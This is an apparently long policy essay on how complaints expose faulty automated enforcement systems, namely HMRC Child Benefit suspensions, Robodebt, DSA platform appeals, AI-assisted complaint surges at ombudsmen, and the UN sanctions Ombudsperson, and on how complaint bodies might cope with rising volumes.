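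By the end of October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. In April 2026 the National Audit Office counted 14,156 of them (59%) as eligible or cleared by a later payroll check, and 9,010 (38%) as ineligible. The rest were still waiting. The 59% may include some people who had left, because HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC denies that it used automated decision-making, since its staff made each decision to suspend.

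Parents complained by telephone, making 85 calls about 871 open cases in the week beginning 11 August, a ratio of about 10%. The ratio fell in mid-September as HMRC opened thousands more cases, then rose to 13% by the end of the month. HMRC had expected more calls and had no target for claimants' experience to compare them with. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so managers who watched only those would have seen no sign of a problem.

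Journalists connected the calls that HMRC had been answering one at a time. The Detail, a Belfast news site, found parents in Northern Ireland who had flown abroad and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where no airline could record them. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* recounts how parents in England then came forward with other versions of the same problem. Only about 800 of the affected claimants, some 3% of the total, lived in Northern Ireland, but their complaints helped to expose the wider fault because they had something in common that a reporter could recognise and explain in a sentence.

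Members of several parties took up the story, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, and the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused HMRC of a "costly error". HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act. Even so, it opened 5,240 new cases in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening cases at the end of the month, apologised, and by mid-November had used payroll records to restore 5,327 payments.

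For months afterwards HMRC could not say how often it had been wrong. BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC's chief executive told the committee in November that more than 3,600 claimants, about 15%, had proved eligible so far. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* put the number of restored payments at 17,000, or 71%, in January. By March HMRC had lowered the figure to 13,700, or 58%, after finding mistakes in its own records, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

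HMRC has pointed to the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation as reassuring. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63. Those 51 were about one in 280 of the people it had wrongly suspended or later cleared, and HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress.

The exercise had a proper purpose. Parents who emigrate and keep claiming will not report themselves, and HMRC might otherwise have no contact with them until the child turns 16. HMRC estimates that the 23,794 cases saved £60 million. It restarted the exercise in March 2026, with the payroll check back in place and at least a month for people to reply before it stops their payments. It opened 50 new cases a week at first and 100 a week from late April.

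### Where each alarm was lost

| | People wrongly affected | Who connected the complaints | Where the alarm was lost | Time before it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Tribunal members, then legal-aid lawyers | The department accepted defeats and kept averaging | About 4 years |
| MiDAS | At least 20,000 | Lawyers for unemployed workers | Many people had no proper notice | 22 months |
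| Dutch childcare benefit | At least 26,000 | A lawyer, the ombudsman, legislators and journalists | Courts upheld the demands | Up to 15 years |
| British Child Benefit | About 14,000 | Journalists, then legislators | HMRC handled calls case by case | 3 months |

Victims complained in all four systems. Tens of thousands wrote, telephoned, appealed or sued, and the systems kept running because of how those complaints were handled. Reforms that only produce more complaints would have helped in Michigan, where people did not know they had anything to appeal, but would probably have helped less in Australia, where the department had already lost 424 times.

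The people who connect complaints face different limits. Carney fully understood the legal fault, but tribunal members can only decide the case before them and cannot take it to the press. An ombudsman may investigate the whole pattern but depends on the government to accept the advice. Legal-aid lawyers can choose a client whose case raises the general question, but the agency can cancel that client's debt, and the lawyers then need another client. Reporters need nobody's permission, but they rely on victims contacting them and on readers caring about people accused of cheating the state. Legislators have the most power over an agency, but in the Dutch case they had asked for the policy.

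Exposure seems to have come fastest where a reporter and a legislative committee took up the same complaints within weeks. But the British case may have moved quickly for other reasons. A parent still living in Belfast could easily show that they had not emigrated, whereas Robodebt's victims had to show that a method of calculation broke the law. HMRC also stopped the payments of nearly 24,000 families in three months, so its victims were angry at the same time. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

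A defender of fire-alarm oversight could fairly argue that it eventually worked, because complaints led to all four exposures and no random audit found the faults first. The National Audit Office and the Michigan auditor both became involved after the worst was over, and the royal commission began in 2022, nearly three years after the government gave up averaging.

But the delay was expensive. If Robodebt collected its A$730 million evenly over about 52 months, about A$450 million came after Carney's first decision. The true figure is probably higher, because the scheme began as a pilot. The Australian government refunded most of that money. The Dutch government cannot give children back their childhoods, and the Michigan claimants who missed the cut-off date received nothing from the settlement.

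The defence also suffers from selection bias. The list contains only systems that somebody exposed, so complaints are bound to look effective at exposing them. A faulty system that nobody has connected to its victims would not appear. Such a system might look like HMRC's pilot, which suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, of whom 1,411 (39%) turned out to be eligible. HMRC judged the pilot a success because its other Child Benefit checks were wrong even more often, and a cross-government board recommended expanding it. There was no comparable outcry. If HMRC had kept the payroll check and expanded slowly, it might have gone on suspending eligible families at that rate without anyone outside noticing.

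### Closing the office that answers

In all four cases, some institution received the complaints. But on 21 March 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it was dissolving three offices that took such complaints. One investigated civil rights violations, one examined conditions in immigration detention, and one helped people having trouble with immigration applications. These offices dealt mainly with the conduct of agents and contractors rather than computer-generated penalties, but the closures illustrate how fire-alarm oversight fails when nobody is there to respond.

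Congress had created all three by law. The department sent dismissal notices to more than 300 employees, and its spokesperson called the offices "internal adversaries" that slowed operations. ProPublica reported that closing the civil rights office froze about 600 investigations. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026), a critical account from two advocacy groups, describes the cuts as dismantling the department's internal accountability.

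Three non-profits sued. In May 2025 the court declined to block the dismissals for the time being, but ordered the department to post notices that the offices remained open and would carry out their legal duties. The department then planned to rehire on a small scale. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists about 20 full-time staff for the civil rights office, which had employed about 150, and five to seven for the detention ombudsman.

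The civil rights office still received 5,989 complaints between 21 March and 12 December 2025 and opened its own investigation into 253 of them (4.2%), according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The lawyers add that the office issued no recommendation memos in that time. In the 2023 fiscal year it had issued 653 recommendations, informal resolutions and pieces of advice. The office also began to require that complaints be written in English and submitted through an online form, which must exclude many people in detention.

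These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, though they rest largely on evidence the department had to disclose. The government replies that it reorganised the offices around the duties the law requires and never abolished them. It says the offices have resumed reviewing complaints, that they have never investigated every complaint they received, and that the law lets them decide how many to pursue. The last point is reasonable, since an office can decline most complaints and still do its job if it pursues the right ones. But it is hard to see how a handful of people could compare thousands of complaints well enough to choose them.

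The detention ombudsman's office has since closed. It had more than 100 employees at the start of 2025 and five a year later. In May 2026 the department said that Congress had shut the office down by leaving some immigration enforcement out of a funding bill. Michigan Public's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) points out that the bill did not require the closure. By then, deaths in immigration custody had reached a record for a fiscal year. Officials attribute the rise to more people being detained. The office used to review every report of a death, so its closure makes that explanation harder to check.

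In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a permanent order restoring the three offices' work. Their lawyers' chronology, Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, records no decision on that request. American Oversight has sued separately to find out how much internal oversight the department can still do (*Complaint*, 2026).

### Records that would reveal a missed alarm

A government could find out fairly cheaply whether it is missing alarms now, mostly by recording what it already hears in a form that somebody can count.

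The most useful record would be the reason for every reversal, including cases an agency concedes before a hearing. In Robodebt, for example, the tribunal would have made about 39,000 decisions in three years, at 13,000 a year. If the 424 rulings against averaging fell within that time, they were about one in 92, and an official reading decisions at random would probably have missed them. A clerk who marked each decision "averaging accepted" or "averaging rejected" would have seen the department losing repeatedly on the same point. A law could then require an agency that had lost, say, ten times for the same reason either to appeal or to change its practice, and to publish which it had done.

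The same record should include telephone calls. If staff had noted why each of those 85 people rang in the second week of August, and 40 of them had said they never left the country, HMRC could have stopped with fewer than a thousand cases open. An agency needs such figures to tell a bad week from a quiet one, but the National Audit Office found that HMRC could not work out how long it took on average to restore a payment, or how many people had received the 14-page letter.

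Michigan's experience suggests that agencies should record whether people received their notices. If 2% of everyone an agency accused had appealed, but 10% of those who opened the letter had, the agency would know that it had a delivery problem and that the low overall rate didn't mean people were satisfied. Bodies that receive complaints should also publish how many they investigate and how many recommendations they make. A count of complaints received would have made the Homeland Security civil rights office look more active than it was.

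Once somebody finds a fault, the agency should search its files for the earliest complaint about it and publish the time between the two. For Robodebt, the delay was at least 32 months, counting from Carney's first decision. A government that had this figure for every fault could see whether it was finding faults sooner after the first complaint.

These records omit faults that nobody has found, but an audit office could estimate their number by logging how each known fault came to light. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose complaints reveal 20 faulty rules across a government's systems in a year, random audits reveal 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The audits have found 4 of the 20 faults that complaints revealed, or one in five. If they find one in five of all faults,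 their 10 imply a total of about 50. Complaints and audits together have found 26, so about 24 remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that auditors are no more likely to find a fault that draws complaints than one that doesn't. But the faults that hurt the most people are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The government should therefore treat 24 as a minimum.

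## Whether complaint bodies can handle millions of cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest test under way of whether the bodies that receive complaints about mass decisions can cope with them. The law lets users challenge an online platform's decision to delete or hide their posts or suspend their accounts, and platforms in the EU have received an average of about 226,000 of these appeals a day. By comparison, HM Revenue and Customs took 85 calls about suspended Child Benefit in a week, few enough for one clerk to have noted the reason for each. The platforms' decisions are private, and 99% of those made in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, but a public law governs how people can contest them.

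### Appeals against platforms' decisions

Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission gave no total for the decisions platforms made, so the share that users appealed cannot be calculated from its figures. If platforms made 10 billion decisions, users appealed 1.65% of them. If they made 50 billion, the share was 0.33%. The platforms were reviewing their own decisions, and the 30% reversal rate does not measure how often they were wrong.

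Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, an independent organisation certified under the Act. Users pay little or nothing, because the platform covers the costs. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms rejected about 29 million appeals in an average half-year, or roughly 16,000 for every independent review. The comparison is crude, because the appeals cover more platforms than the reviews do.

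One of the nine bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. According to its *Transparency Report*, it made 10,285 decisions that year, and each took 65 days on average. To review every appeal that platforms reject, Europe would need about 5,600 bodies working at that rate.

The Centre examined only 2,907 of the 10,285 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378 (72%), the platform did not supply the post or account material in dispute, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting the defaults as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the material. Expired claims inflate YouTube's dispute figures in much the same way.

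The Centre had the least success with account suspensions, which are the closest thing in this system to an enforcement penalty. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them and could review fewer than 150. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the material for review in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. Hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because in most cases the Centre did not have the material to review.

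The system does better with wrongful leniency, an error that usually draws no complaint, because anyone can see a public post. In 39% of the Centre's eligible disputes, the complainant wanted a platform to remove a post. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of the leniency cases it reviewed, compared with 52% of the cases about removed posts. Three civil society groups that had gone looking for violations supplied more than 1,000 of the leniency cases.

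Winning a case often doesn't change what the platform does. The Centre knows of only a handful of those groups' cases in which the platform followed its decision. Another settlement body, User Rights, has tracked its results more closely. Two of its staff report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) that the final outcome matched the body's decision in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% on Meta's platforms. In 66% of the content restriction decisions where User Rights had expected the platform to provide the relevant material, it didn't have that material.

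### Whether reversals repair the filters

The 50 million reversals corrected individual cases, but they do not show whether platforms became less likely to repeat the mistakes. A large number of reversals could even be a sign that they did not. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 100,000 posts a month and the platform restores 20,000 of them on appeal. If nobody repairs the filter, the platform will report 240,000 reversals that year. If engineers halve the filter's errors after the first month, it will report only 130,000, although far fewer people will have lost a post.

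Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that studying settlement bodies' decisions together can reveal recurring faults. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has a stake in the idea, but there is some evidence for it. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and other minorities. The Centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platforms' own rules. digiQ chose the posts, so this is not an error rate for Slovak hate speech, but it is a good reason to check whether the platforms' filters work properly in Slovak.

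The Centre rules only on the post in each complaint and makes no general observations about policy. It has passed summaries of the groups' cases to the Commission and the board of national regulators, at their invitation. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such rulings to adjust their filters and retrain moderators, which would save them dispute fees. They give no example of a platform that has done this. A company that leaves up a post that a reviewer has ruled against seems unlikely to search for similar posts.

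### Eighty-four surges

Few public bodies have a large platform's resources, and chatbots have made it much easier to write to them. This could lead to what Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call "agentic flooding", a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI tools and strains a public body's capacity. Their study, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, released in August 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether this is happening.

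A Google Gemini model identified 2,288 services that might be affected, across 12 countries and 13 areas such as tax, benefits and the courts. A service entered the dataset only if AI offered a plausible way of making requests easier, there was evidence that requests had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. The last condition excluded the most candidates. After further searches by AI and a check by a human reviewer, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions remained.

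Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the rest. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases and longer or more complex in 90%. Half the cases showed both changes. In another 34, requests became longer or more complex without a clear rise in number, and in the other 8 they became more numerous without clearly becoming longer or more complex. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

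Complex complaints may be over-represented among those that officials identify as AI-assisted, because they can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes. If AI helped ten thousand people fill in such a form, the agency would notice only that it had received more forms than usual.

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and think collapse is unlikely. They worry more that governments will impose fees and other barriers because these are quick to introduce.

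Schmitz and colleagues also warn that their data cannot prove that AI caused any of the surges or show how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of those rises began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They argue that any other explanation would have to account for so many officials in different countries independently making the mistake of blaming AI. This argument has some force, but officials read the same news, and an office with a backlog has a reason to prefer a cause outside its control. The search also looked only for surges, so it would have missed services where people used AI and demand stayed level.

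### Rises that began before ChatGPT

The Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords in England, accepted 2,253 cases in 2020–21 and more than 13,000 in 2025–26. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) predicted a further 60% increase in the following year, in a business plan announcement that did not mention AI. According to SNG, a housing association, the Ombudsman accepted 8,176 cases in 2023–24, up 60% from the year before. That implies about 5,100 cases in 2022–23, the year ChatGPT appeared, which is already more than double the 2020–21 figure.

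Press reports can confuse the number of complaints a body receives with the number it decides. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that complaints to the Housing Ombudsman had risen from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000. Those numbers closely match the ombudsman's formal decisions, called determinations. SNG's figures imply about 2,640 determinations in 2022–23, and Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* gives 7,008 for 2024–25. If TechCrunch's numbers are determinations, the rise suggests growing capacity, with output up about 165% in two years. The ombudsman still fell behind in 2023–24, when it accepted 8,176 cases and issued 5,465 determinations. It now plans to hire almost 80 more caseworkers.

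The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, has seen a much larger rise. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints to the CFPB nearly tripled before ChatGPT existed, then roughly doubled in each of the last two years. The agency mainly blames credit repair companies, which charge people to improve their credit records and, it says, misuse the complaint system. Credit reports accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025. The agency has also acknowledged that people use ChatGPT to draft complaints, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). AI may well have made it easier for credit repair companies to produce complaints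 in bulk, in which case the two explanations overlap.

Other British bodies are also receiving more complaints, and they don't know why either. For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen bodies that investigate complaints. He found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it. In *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman reported its busiest year on record and said it was working with another ombudsman to understand the causes. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

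Staff who handle the correspondence are more certain. In November 2026 a senior caseworker for a Labour MP told the Guardian that AI had played some part in half the emails the office received. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said complaints to councils used to average about two pages and that most were now ten times as long. The longest she knew of was about 200 pages. Some cited Canadian cases, or cases that did not exist. The leader of Enfield council in London described a significant rise in parking appeals, which are more clearly complaints about enforcement. These are impressions from people under pressure, and the count at Transport for London shows a more modest rise. It received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, which the Guardian put at only 5% above its previous peak.

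### When effort stops being a signal

Lupia and McCubbins listed visible effort as one reason to believe someone. Suppose half of all complaints are valid, and 60% of people with a valid complaint write a long, careful letter, compared with 20% of everyone else. Three in four long letters would then contain a valid complaint, so a busy office would benefit from reading them first. Once a chatbot writes a long letter for everybody, the office can no longer use length to tell which complaints are valid.

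This matters most when an office can't read everything. A hypothetical ombudsman has the staff to examine 10,000 complaints a year. It receives 8,000, half of them valid, so it examines them all and finds 4,000 wrongs. After chatbots become common, it receives 40,000, a quarter of them valid. It can't tell which are valid in advance, so it examines 10,000 at random and finds 2,500 wrongs, 1,500 fewer than before.

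In general, if *K* is the number of complaints the staff can examine and *v* is the share that are valid, then once complaints exceed *K*,

wrongs found = *K* × *v*

Extra complaints do harm whenever they lower *v*. To find 4,000 wrongs again, the ombudsman would have to examine 16,000 complaints or find a way to choose 10,000 of which 40% were valid. Longer letters reduce *K*. If each complaint took twice as long to read, the staff would examine 5,000 and find 1,250 wrongs.

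But the 40,000 complaints include 10,000 valid ones, which is 6,000 more than before. If the number of wrongs hasn't changed, those 6,000 people were already being wronged but not complaining. A random draw would give them about 1,500 of the 2,500 remedies, and would give about 1,000 to the 4,000 people who would have complained anyway. Three-quarters of those 4,000 would lose a remedy they would once have received. If they were mostly confident professionals, and the newcomers are mostly people who couldn't have written a complaint letter themselves, some would accept fewer remedies in total in exchange for a fairer queue, though it would be better not to have to choose between them.

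Reading complaints at random also wastes information about faulty systems. If one bad rule causes 5% of the valid complaints, the ombudsman would have found 200 complaints about it in the quiet year. In the busy year 500 arrive, but staff read only about 125 of them. Software that grouped all 40,000 complaints by subject could bring the 500 together without judging whether any of them was valid. Staff could then examine 20 and, if the rule was faulty, ask the agency to correct it for everyone. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends this general approach of turning individual benefits that a public body can't provide at scale into collective ones that it can.

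Evidence from real complaint bodies is mixed on whether *v* is falling. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) reported that the rate at which it found maladministration fell by only two percentage points in 2024–25, while complaints were still rising. According to Housing Today, the ombudsman upheld roughly 85% of the cases it investigated. But it had already accepted these cases for investigation, so any groundless complaints may have dropped out earlier.

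At the CFPB, the share of credit-report complaints that brought relief fell from 2024 to 2025, but the number almost certainly rose. ProPublica reported that more than half of the over 2.3 million complaints in 2024 had brought relief, usually a correction to the record. In 2025, companies gave non-monetary relief in 40% of the 5.3 million credit-report complaints the CFPB sent them, or about 2.1 million. About nine in ten of the 2024 complaints would have had to bring relief to match that number.

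The CFPB avoided the imaginary ombudsman's problem by forwarding complaints to the companies concerned instead of deciding them itself. It forwards 97% within a day, and the company writes the answer. This lets the CFPB handle far more complaints, but it also lets the accused party judge them. "Relief" is also a poor measure of whether a complaint was valid, since a credit bureau might delete an accurate record of a debt because arguing about it would be more trouble.

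### Whom each remedy silences

An overloaded complaint body has to reduce the number of complaints, choose among them, or pay for more capacity. The first two leave some people unheard, and the method used largely determines which people.

**Fees** stop people with small losses or no cash from complaining. Suppose a complaint costs $20, refunded to anyone who wins. Someone with a one-in-four chance of success would lose $15 of that on average, which cancels the expected gain from challenging a $60 penalty, even if an AI agent writes the challenge for free. Challenging a $400 penalty would still be worthwhile, with an expected gain of $85, but only for someone who can find $20 in the week their benefit stops. Fees do deter groundless complaints, but a guilty person who has the money and faces a large penalty will still pay.

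The decision-maker can pay instead. Social landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman through a flat fee of £9.64 a year for each home, so a landlord that draws twice as many complaints pays no more. Ten landlords account for 30% of the open cases. CIH (2026), the professional body for housing, has suggested giving landlords like these extra support and charging them for it. Platforms already pay more under the DSA when more users dispute their decisions. Charging decision-makers for disputes doesn't deter complainants and gives decision-makers a reason to make fewer mistakes, but it requires a safeguard against groups that file groundless disputes to run up the bill.

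Caps on the number of complaints restrict groups that complain on behalf of others. If Appeals Centre Europe had accepted only 50 disputes from each organisation, the three civil society groups could have filed 150 instead of more than 1,000, and the pattern in Slovak might never have appeared. Caps on length do less harm, because a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it can lengthen one. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission only asks people to send something short. A length cap is most likely to hurt people who have complicated cases and no help summarising them. It also doesn't stop people from filing large numbers of short complaints.

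**Structured forms** give people no way to report a problem that isn't on the list. A form could ask the seasonal worker which month's income was wrong, what the right figure was, and for a payslip. Staff could check the answers in minutes and count them by cause, which they couldn't do with letters. But whoever writes the form has to know in advance what can go wrong, and the most valuable complaint may be about a fault that nobody has imagined. In Citron's Colorado example, the software asked whether a woman was a beggar, and a form probably wouldn't have listed that fault. A space for other problems would help if somebody read a sample of the answers.

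**AI triage** can reject valid complaints, and the people who made them may never find out. Suppose a tool sorts the 40,000 complaints and passes on 80% of the valid ones but only 20% of the rest. It selects 14,000 complaints, 8,000 of them valid. Staff who examine 10,000 of these at random will find about 5,700 valid ones, more than twice as many as without the tool and more than in the quiet year. But the other 2,000 valid complaints will not be considered, and if they mostly come from people who write poor English, the tool has restored an old barrier in a hidden form. Staff could check by reading 500 of the 26,000 complaints it rejected. They should find about 38 valid ones, enough to notice if the complainants had something in common.

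According to Goodwin, the CFPB has acknowledged that credit bureaus already use software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. This may catch complaints from credit repair companies, but it will also catch those from unconnected people who asked the same chatbot for help. People wronged by the same faulty rule are especially likely to describe it in the same words, so the filter may throw out the best evidence of a fault that affects many people.

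The CFPB has added a further barrier by directing people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, and it plans stricter identity checks. In 2025, 88% of those who complained about credit reports said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, though companies report different rates. The rule will mainly stop complaints from people who give up after a first refusal. A lawyer quoted by the National Association of Consumer Advocates called the rule an apparent "effort to stifle complaints", while the CFPB says it is protecting a dispute procedure that the law already provides.

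Of these methods, grouping complaints and charging the decision-maker seem the most promising, since neither depends on discouraging people from complaining. Both take time to set up, so an office that suddenly receives five times its usual number of complaints will probably introduce a fee or a cap instead.

### Testing it with penalty letters

An agency could measure the benefit and the burden of AI-written complaints in one experiment. Suppose it sends 200,000 penalty letters and includes a link to a free AI drafting tool in a random half of them. An audit finds an error rate of 2%, so about 2,000 people in each half were wrongly penalized. Reviewers then judge every complaint without knowing which half it came from.

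If 40 wronged people complain in the ordinary half and 400 in the half offered the tool, the tool has raised the complaint rate among wronged people from 2% to 20%. If groundless complaints also rise from 40 to 1,200, the valid share has fallen from a half to a quarter. The agency could then calculate how many more reviewers it would need and compare their wages with what the additional 360 wronged people had recovered. Some people in the ordinary half would use their own chatbots, so the experiment would measure the effect of offering a tool rather than of AI as a whole. The agency could test a fee or a structured form in the same way, using the audit to help estimate how many wronged people each one deterred.

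To answer the question about systems, the platforms would have to publish how many decisions they make and let outsiders audit a random sample for each language and rule. Auditors could then measure the error rate for hate speech before and after a series of rulings against the platforms, both in Slovak and in a language with few disputes. If errors fell in Slovak and stayed level in the other language, the complaints would probably have improved the filter as well as the individual decisions.

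## Complaints against international enforcement bodies

The original case for fire alarms depended on legislators having an electoral reason to act on complaints, since getting someone's benefit penalty cancelled can win that person's vote. People whom the United Nations Security Council puts on a sanctions list, or whom a foreign government pursues through Interpol, usually can't vote for the officials responsible. They can still complain, but whoever receives the complaint needs another reason to act on it.

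### Complaining about a government under a treaty

Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, applied the distinction between patrols and alarms to treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a central body inspects what governments are doing, which is a patrol. The North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation, which the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated alongside the free trade agreement NAFTA, created an alarm. Any person or non-governmental group living in the three countries could allege that one of the governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. Complainants did not have to be citizens of the country they accused, so a Mexican group could complain about Nova Scotia.

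The complaint went to a secretariat, which decided whether to ask the government for a response. After reading the reply, the secretariat could recommend preparing a "factual record" of what had happened. The three countries' environment ministers then voted on whether to allow the record, and voted again on whether to publish it. Approval took two of the three votes. An accused government couldn't stop an investigation alone, but it needed only one ally, and both other governments knew they might be accused next.

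The procedure could only make a government explain itself. It carried no sanctions, and the secretariat could neither recommend a remedy nor conclude that the government had failed to enforce its law. By February 2004 people had filed 47 complaints in about ten years, and the secretariat had completed ten factual records. Some observers credited one of these with shrinking a development at Cozumel, in Mexico, and protecting the reef there. Raustiala thought it was too early to judge the effects, and suggested that the best evidence was the governments' own behaviour. They considered curtailing the procedure in 2000, backed off when environmental groups objected, and later narrowed several factual records by resolution, which suggests they didn't consider the records harmless.

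Complaint numbers were a poor guide to which government was worst. Relative to population, Canada drew about 15 times as many complaints as the United States. Raustiala suggests this was likely because Americans could already sue under their own environmental laws and had less need of a procedure that ended in a report.

Raustiala argues that fire alarms work best when many people have the relevant information and the evidence stays where it is. People who fish in a polluted river will notice the pollution, and the river will still be there when an investigator arrives. Inspectors are better suited to finding a secret weapons laboratory. By this reasoning, alarms are poorly suited to sanctions lists and police notices, because the evidence is usually in one government's files. Accused people may know they are innocent but not know which claims they have to disprove.

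The governments adopted the alarm to get NAFTA through Congress, not because they thought it was the best design. Congress was closely divided, and American environmental groups, which could threaten the agreement's passage, wanted something like the citizen lawsuits they knew from American law. Canada and Mexico accepted this as a condition of the trade deal. Once NAFTA had passed, the groups had less leverage and the governments found it easier to weaken the procedure. Mexicans were therefore able to use it to complain about their own government largely because of pressure from American voters. People accused of supporting terrorism can't expect a popular campaign of that kind, and those on the Security Council's list got their complaint procedure mainly because of a court.

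### Why Kadi led to an Ombudsperson

The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida and Islamic State. UN member states must freeze their assets, stop them from travelling and deny them arms. A committee with the same 15 member states as the Council decides who goes on the list.

In 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. At the time, a person could be removed from the list only if a government took up their case and every member of the committee agreed. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that carried out its decision. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer it.

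The judgment did not bind the Security Council, but it left European governments with a duty to the UN that they could not carry out under EU law. Others on the list could bring the same case. In December 2009 the Council passed Resolution 1904, which created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list.

At first, the Ombudsperson could set out the arguments but not recommend a result, and a single committee member could still block a removal. In 2010 a lower EU court ruled for Kadi again, finding that the new procedure did not give him effective judicial protection. The Council strengthened the procedure the following year in Resolution 1989. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it. Any member can also refer the case to the Security Council itself, where a permanent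 member could veto the removal. The governments that run the list can therefore still override the Ombudsperson, but only a permanent member can do so alone.

The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, nearly 11 years after listing him.

### Asking to leave the list

Yassine Chekkouri's request took more than 14 months, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The Ombudsperson sent it to the committee in June 2023 and spent six months gathering information from governments. The Ombudsperson then spent four months on dialogue, which normally includes an interview with the petitioner, and on writing a detailed report. The Ombudsperson presented that report to the committee in June 2024. In August the committee decided to remove Chekkouri, who received formal notice and a redacted copy in September.

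The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today and does not review the original decision. Richard Malanjum acknowledged as Ombudsperson that a petitioner "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing", since the committee lists people without hearing from them. But a removal does not prove that the listing was a mistake, because the petitioner may have belonged to Al-Qaida in 2005 and left it years ago.

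By 28 March 2025 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 requests for removal from the sanctions list, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The full procedure had led to 105 decisions, with 72 requests granted and 33 refused. The successful requests removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The committee granted another request that June, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The 69% success rate in the first 105 cases would reflect badly on most agencies, but it provides little information about listed people who have never requested removal.

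Few listed people make requests. The office received no new ones between late March and late September 2024, and accepted one in the following six months. Malanjum found that listed people often did not know about the procedure, and thought this might explain the low numbers. He gave talks in south-east Asia and published a booklet. Both were probably worthwhile, but people in hiding or in prison are unlikely to come across them.

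Petitioners no longer need a government's support, because the UN Office of the Ombudsperson requires them to file the request themselves. This helps a refugee whose own government supplied the accusation. But the Ombudsperson still depends on governments for evidence, and seven governments did not reply in the two cases completed between March and September 2024. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified information. If the accusing government has not signed one, the petitioner may be disputing a file that even the Ombudsperson cannot read.

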